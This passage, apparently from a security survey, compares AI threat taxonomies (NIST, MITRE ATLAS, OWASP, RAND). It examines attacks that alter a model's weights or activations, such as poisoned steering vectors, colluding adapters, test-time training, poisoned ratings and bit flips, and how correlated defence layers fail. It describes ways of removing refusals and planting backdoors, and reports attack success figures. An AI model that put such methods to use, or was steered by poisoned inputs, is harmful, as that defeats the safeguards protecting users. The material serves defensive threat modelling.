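|---|---|---|
| People who send messages | None | Filters, refusal training, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers |
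| Adapter makers | Everything trained into the weights | Adapter checks, tests of the combination served, output filters |
| Suppliers of steering vectors | Refusal training | Output filters, removal of the vector's harmful part |
| Writers of retrieved documents | Everything trained into the weights, if the assistant trains on documents | Data moderation, perplexity-shift detection, output filters, restoring the weights after each answer |
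| People who rate answers | Everything trained into the weights | Feedback filters, tests before release, a return to an earlier version |
| The operator of the servers | Every filter and check that runs there | Full enclaves, and proofs that customers check themselves |
| Anyone who might leak the weights | On the leaked copy, all external filters and checks | Tamper-resistant training, and knowledge left out of the training data |

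Which defences still work also depends on the attacker's goal. Perplexity-shift detection measures whether the model has become more willing to answer harmful questions. If someone edits a web page so that the assistant recommends a faulty product, training on the page may leave that measure unchanged. An output filter that looks for dangerous content would also let the recommendation through. The company can then mostly just check the document itself and restore the weights. Restoring the weights keeps the false claim from reaching people whose questions don't retrieve the page.

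Output filters appear in four of the seven rows because they don't depend on the assistant's weights. The company should run them where customers can't load adapters, since a backdoored adapter in the filter would weaken the defences in all four rows.

### Do layers cover one another's gaps?

No single defence has to be perfect if several are combined, but the benefit depends on how much their failures overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

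For two layers that judge the same input, with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed write the combined failure rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is now the correlation between their failures. With two failure rates of 10%, the result is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations for systems that approve or block an AI agent's actions. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions would together have missed 1.1% if they failed independently, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. By Yang's measure, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to about 1.8 to 2.1.

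Yang's study is good evidence for combining different kinds of defence layer, but no attacker in it adapted to the defences. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B against attackers who adapted to them. The safeguards included the guard model, two probes that read activations, and a filter for unusual text. Five of the seven made no clear difference to the attacker's success. One probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but blocked none of the attacks, because the attacker searched for prompts that the probe scored as harmless. Together, the safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests in one test, compared with the 60% predicted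 from testing each one separately.

The safeguards often failed on the same requests, but this doesn't prove a shared weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguards also succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that.

A change to the weights gives a clearer reason for layers to fail together. Suppose refusal training, circuit breakers and an activation monitor each miss 10% of ordinary attacks, independently. Together they miss 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attackers can change the weights, and that doing so defeats all three. The combined failure rate becomes

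0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%. Adding a fourth layer inside the weights would lower this only to about 5.0%, while a separate output filter that caught 80% of the remaining attacks would lower it to about 1%.

Defences outside the weights can also share assumptions. Data moderation and output monitoring both failed against the attack by Davies and colleagues because they check one example at a time. Signing, enclaves and verifiable inference use very different technology, but all three allow a malicious adapter to run once the company has approved it.

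## Where do existing threat taxonomies fall short?

The main threat taxonomies all include attackers who change a model, but most describe someone who tampers with it before release or breaks into the system that runs it. Their coverage is weaker for customers, document writers and raters who change the weights by using a service as its provider intended.

### NIST's two definitions of model control

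*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which it takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy treats predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots, and lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI.

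| Capability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training examples |
| Model control | The attacker inserts a Trojan trigger into the model, or sends malicious updates in federated learning |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model |
| Label limit | The attacker can't change the labels on training examples |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses |
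| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions |

A Trojan trigger sets off hidden behaviour, as in a backdoor. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a central server.

Vassilev and colleagues place control over a predictive model's parameters in the training stage. In the deployment stage, after training has finished, attackers mainly alter the model's inputs or extract information from it. This division suits an ordinary image classifier, but it leaves out a model whose weights change while it serves users.

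For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker capabilities: training data control, query access, resource control and model control. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. Model control is broader than before and now means the ability to modify the model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers can use this capability to poison a model or to remove its refusals, which the taxonomy calls fine-tuning circumvention.

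NIST's taxonomy covers fine-tuning services and open weights, but it treats them as one capability. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it for weeks with any loss function and run it without filters, while a customer of a fine-tuning service can use only the data and settings that the provider accepts. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the defence Booster protected one model well against an attacker under limits that a fine-tuning service could enforce, but not against someone who could fine-tune freely. A claim that a model resists attackers with "model control" could refer to either kind of attacker.

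The part of the taxonomy on generative AI also keeps fine-tuning in the training stage. Its deployment-stage attacks exploit prompts, retrieved text, unsafe handling of the model's output, and agents. A diagram of attacks that enable misuse includes fine-tuning circumvention, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse, so an analyst who works from the index could miss it.

### ATLAS, OWASP and RAND

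MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The September 2025 version contains 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from one project.

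The closest match to partial control is MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, a technique that covers changes to weights, changes to architecture and malware hidden in a model file. Its sub-technique for weights, *Poison AI Model*, includes editing them directly, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and other interference with training. Its sub-technique for architecture, *Modify AI Model Architecture*, includes adding layers or extra processing steps, and inserting a separate network that reacts to particular inputs.

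OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents for its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells security testing, the Supply Chain entry covers adapters as well as base models and training data. The Data and Model Poisoning entry covers every point at which a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and now includes fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour. The previous edition's entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, named only three stages: pre-training, fine-tuning and the conversion of text into numerical vectors.

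OWASP's longer guide, the AI Exchange, includes "direct runtime model poisoning", a category missing from the Top 10. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* defines it as altering the parameters inside a live system. This is the clearest exception to the complaint that taxonomies ignore changes to running weights. OWASP treats it as a conventional security problem and recommends checking the model's integrity while it runs.

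*Model Manipulation*, an entry in a guide by the US research institute RAND, covers anyone who alters, replaces or steals a pretrained model. It has the broadest account of where attackers can hide malicious functions, since it includes the model's configuration and runtime environment. RAND lists four routes of attack: compromised suppliers, insiders, unauthorised access, and tampering during the model's build or packaging. It rates the difficulty of these attacks as moderate and their consequences as high.

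### Six cases

The table checks these definitions against six kinds of partial control: a steering vector computed from poisoned example texts, a pair of colluding adapters, test-time training on a user's text, a document that a hypernetwork turns into an adapter, poisoned ratings, and a bit flip in a graphics card's memory. Researchers have tested all but the hypernetwork attack. Where a definition is vague, the table gives the closest category, though other readers might choose a different one.

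| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned steering vector | No clear place | Modify AI Model Architecture, loosely | Supply Chain, loosely | Fits, as a change to the configuration |
| Colluding adapters | Model poisoning | Two: Poison AI Model and Publish Poisoned Models | Supply Chain | Fits, through the supply chain |
| Test-time training | Two: fine-tuning circumvention and data poisoning | Poison AI Model, though the change is temporary | Two: Data and Model Poisoning, and Prompt Injection | Doesn't fit |
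| Document turned into an adapter | Two: indirect prompt injection by its route, model poisoning by its result | Two: prompt injection by its route, Poison AI Model by its result | Two: Data and Model Poisoning, and Prompt Injection | Doesn't fit |
| Poisoned ratings | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data and Model Poisoning | Doesn't fit |
| Bit flip | Model control by its result, but attacks on hardware are out of scope | Poison AI Model | No clear place in the Top 10; direct runtime model poisoning in the AI Exchange | Fits, through weak isolation |

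The steering vector is the hardest to place. The company computes it without training, so the example texts aren't training data. The company also doesn't change the weights, although adding the vector has the same effect as changing a bias. The model doesn't read the texts while it answers users, whereas it would read a poisoned web page then. OWASP's Vector and Embedding Weaknesses entry concerns the numerical vectors that software uses to search for similar documents, not steering vectors.

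Poisoned ratings fit three of the four lists well. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may collect data for reinforcement learning from large numbers of people, which gives an attacker a way in. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* includes changes to labels, and a rating is a kind of label. But the two routes MITRE names are a compromised supplier and prior access to the system, and someone can poison ratings without either by clicking a thumbs-up button.

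The colluding adapters show that a threat can be classified correctly and still get the wrong remedy. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers attackers who upload poisoned models to a public registry, and adapters are distributed the same way. Respan's supply-chain advice emphasises signatures, hashes and integrity checks. Both adapters would pass these checks because nobody has altered them since publication, and the harm comes from adding them together.

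RAND's entry covers the three cases in which someone supplies a tampered component or interferes with the machine, but not the three in which the service works as designed and changes its own weights in response to a user or a document. RAND treats some other threats in separate entries, so its guide may cover these three cases elsewhere.

### When training happens during deployment

Existing taxonomies fall short largely because they treat training and deployment as separate stages. Test-time training runs a training step while the model handles a request, so the same text is both user input and training data.

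*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the security training company HackerDNA, distinguishes poisoning, which builds harmful behaviour into the model, from prompt injection, which introduces it at run time. An attack through test-time training fits both descriptions, because the attacker sends text at run time and the service then updates the weights in response, though only for one answer.

OWASP recognises most parts of this problem, but on separate pages of its AI Exchange. *2. Input threats* gives "inference-time attacks" as another name for crafted inputs, which would lead readers to think that every attack during inference is a prompt. A different page describes changes to live parameters. *3. Development-time threats* points out that when a model trains continuously on new data, some of its training data is in the running system, and the operator has to protect it there.

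The division can also leave a company with attacks that no team is responsible for catching. Suppose one team screens training data before release and another filters prompts afterwards. The first team never sees the text a user submits for test-time training. The second team sees it, but may check only whether the original model would respond badly to it, not how the model would behave after training on it.

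### Where an attack enters and what it changes

Existing taxonomies mostly sort attacks by where they enter, such as a prompt, a dataset or a supplier. This helps a company decide whom to keep out, but it doesn't show what an attacker who gets in can do. If someone edits a web page that a company's hosted assistant will retrieve, what they gain depends on how the company has built the assistant.

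| What the assistant does with the page | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the prompt | Activations only | While the page stays in the conversation |
| Trains on it before answering | Weights | One answer, if the company restores the weights |
| Converts it into an adapter and keeps the result | The weights the model uses with that adapter | Until the company deletes or regenerates the adapter |

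All three begin with what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. Only the first leaves the weights behind the model's safeguards unchanged.

Sorting attacks only by their result would hide differences in how to prevent them. An uploaded adapter, a few training steps and a set of bit flips can all weaken refusals, and a company can look for that damage with the same harmful test questions. To prevent the attacks, however, it needs to screen uploads, restrict training and protect memory. A threat model therefore has to record both how an attacker changes the weights and what the change does.

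### Persistence and scope

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five properties, none of which covers how long a change lasts or how many people it affects. RAND's entry has fields only for description, difficulty and consequences. MITRE's ATLAS does address persistence by grouping some techniques under the aim of keeping a foothold in a system, but it describes manipulating a model as giving the attacker a persistent change. That isn't true of test-time training if the service restores the weights after each answer.

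OWASP pays more attention to persistence when the attack consists of text. Respan warns that an injection saved in an assistant's long-term memory or document store affects every later session that reads it. For poisoned models, HackerDNA lists rechecking the data, retraining the model or replacing it as remedies. These remedies suit a shared model that has learned from bad ratings, but they are excessive for a malicious adapter, which the company can unload, and irrelevant to temporary weights that are already gone.

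An attack's scope affects which attack deserves attention first. A customer who removes refusals from their own session and a rater who plants insecure code in everyone's answers may both count as poisoning the model, but a company that mainly wants to protect its users should deal with the rater first.

### The case for leaving things out

There are reasons for these omissions. Vassilev and colleagues focus on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. They don't claim to cover every attack, and they count more than 11,000 papers published in the field between 2021 and July 2024. They plan to update the taxonomy as new attacks appear.

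Leaving bit flips to cybersecurity is reasonable for prevention, since the main protections are error-correcting memory and keeping untrusted programs off the GPU. It works less well for detection, because someone who knows Rowhammer only as a way to crash machines or steal data may not think to check whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

OWASP has a different constraint, because its list must stay at ten entries. Its contributors put newer attacks into existing entries because, Respan reports, they thought thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. A developer whose assistant has permission to delete files probably has more urgent problems than colluding adapters. Such a list is clearly in demand, since OWASP recorded more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

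The 2026 ranking also uses recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's guide, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. Incident data makes up a quarter of each entry's ranking, and a vote among practitioners makes up the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP attributes this to defenders working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

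Incident counts could also understate attacks on weights, because a victim may never notice a narrow change in a model's behaviour, or may notice it and blame an ordinary mistake. ATLAS has a better way to include such attacks before they cause known incidents, which is to grade each technique by the evidence for it. Its "feasible" grade means that the technique has worked in a research setting, and five of the six cases would meet that standard.

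Invicti also quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage a fooled model can do. This is the best argument for short lists, because limiting the damage makes the exact attack less important. An assistant without permission to move money can't move it, whether the attacker used a prompt or a poisoned adapter. Restricting permissions helps less when the answer itself is harmful, such as a false recommendation or insecure code that a programmer copies.

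A taxonomy isn't always at fault when an attack fits two of its categories. ATLAS describes separate steps that can be combined, so an attacker who poisons an adapter and then publishes it ought to match two techniques. The overlap is a problem only when the categories call for different remedies and the analyst can't tell which applies. Most of the six cases don't need their own categories. Adding persistence, scope and resulting control to the existing entries would resolve more of the confusion than adding six new categories.

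### Do academic schemes do better?

Che and colleagues divide attacks into those on inputs, activations and weights. Three of the cases fit these categories easily, since the steering vector acts on activations, and the adapters and the bit flip act on weights. The division also separates hosted chat from direct changes to the model, which suits their experiments because their attackers make each change themselves.

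In the other three cases, the attacker supplies a user's text, a web page or a rating from outside, and the company's own software uses it to change the weights. These attackers can change more than "input-level" suggests, but they can't choose the change as freely as "model-level" implies. *SoK*, the survey of models on phones, adds an execution level, which helps with attacks on running software and hardware but doesn't resolve these cases.

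Antonelli and colleagues' notation for test-time training, θ′ = T(θ, D; λ), is more helpful here because an analyst can ask separately who controls the starting weights θ, the data D, the settings λ and the procedure T. Someone who publishes a backdoored model controls θ, a user of test-time training controls D, and a customer of a fine-tuning service may control D and part of λ. The notation can also describe a hypernetwork if T is the network that turns a document into weights. It has no term for who receives the answers from θ′, so scope needs a separate entry.

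### A template for stating the threat

A short form can record what the categories leave out. The example below covers Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack on the lowercase vector for Llama 3.1 8B, because the steering vector was the hardest case to classify. In this hypothetical, a company uses the published texts in its assistant.

| Field | Example: a poisoned steering vector |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant comply with harmful requests while the vector still produces lowercase answers |
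| Knowledge | A local copy of the model, including its weights |
| Route | Publish 20 pairs of texts, from which the company computes the vector |
| What the attacker chooses | Replacements for about 120 tokens, but not the instruction that defines the trait |
| What changes | Activations, through one fixed vector whose strength the company sets |
| Timing | The attacker acts before deployment, and the vector acts during every answer |
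| Persistence | Until the company removes the vector or computes a new one from clean texts |
| Scope | Everyone whose requests use the vector |
| Attempts | Unlimited searching on the local copy, then one published set of texts |
| Outside the attacker's control | The company's weights, output filters and private tests |
| Evidence | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% with the clean vector to 55% |
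| Closest category | ATLAS, Modify AI Model Architecture, with the date of the version consulted |

The date of an OWASP list matters because category labels can change meaning between editions. According to Respan, LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list.

Filling in the form also shows when a result no longer applies. An attacker who uploaded a finished vector instead of publishing texts would choose all 4,096 numbers directly. The company would have no source texts to inspect, and the 55% would no longer be a good estimate of what the attacker could achieve. If the attacker could also set the vector's strength, the company would have to repeat its safety tests across the whole range of strengths its software accepts.
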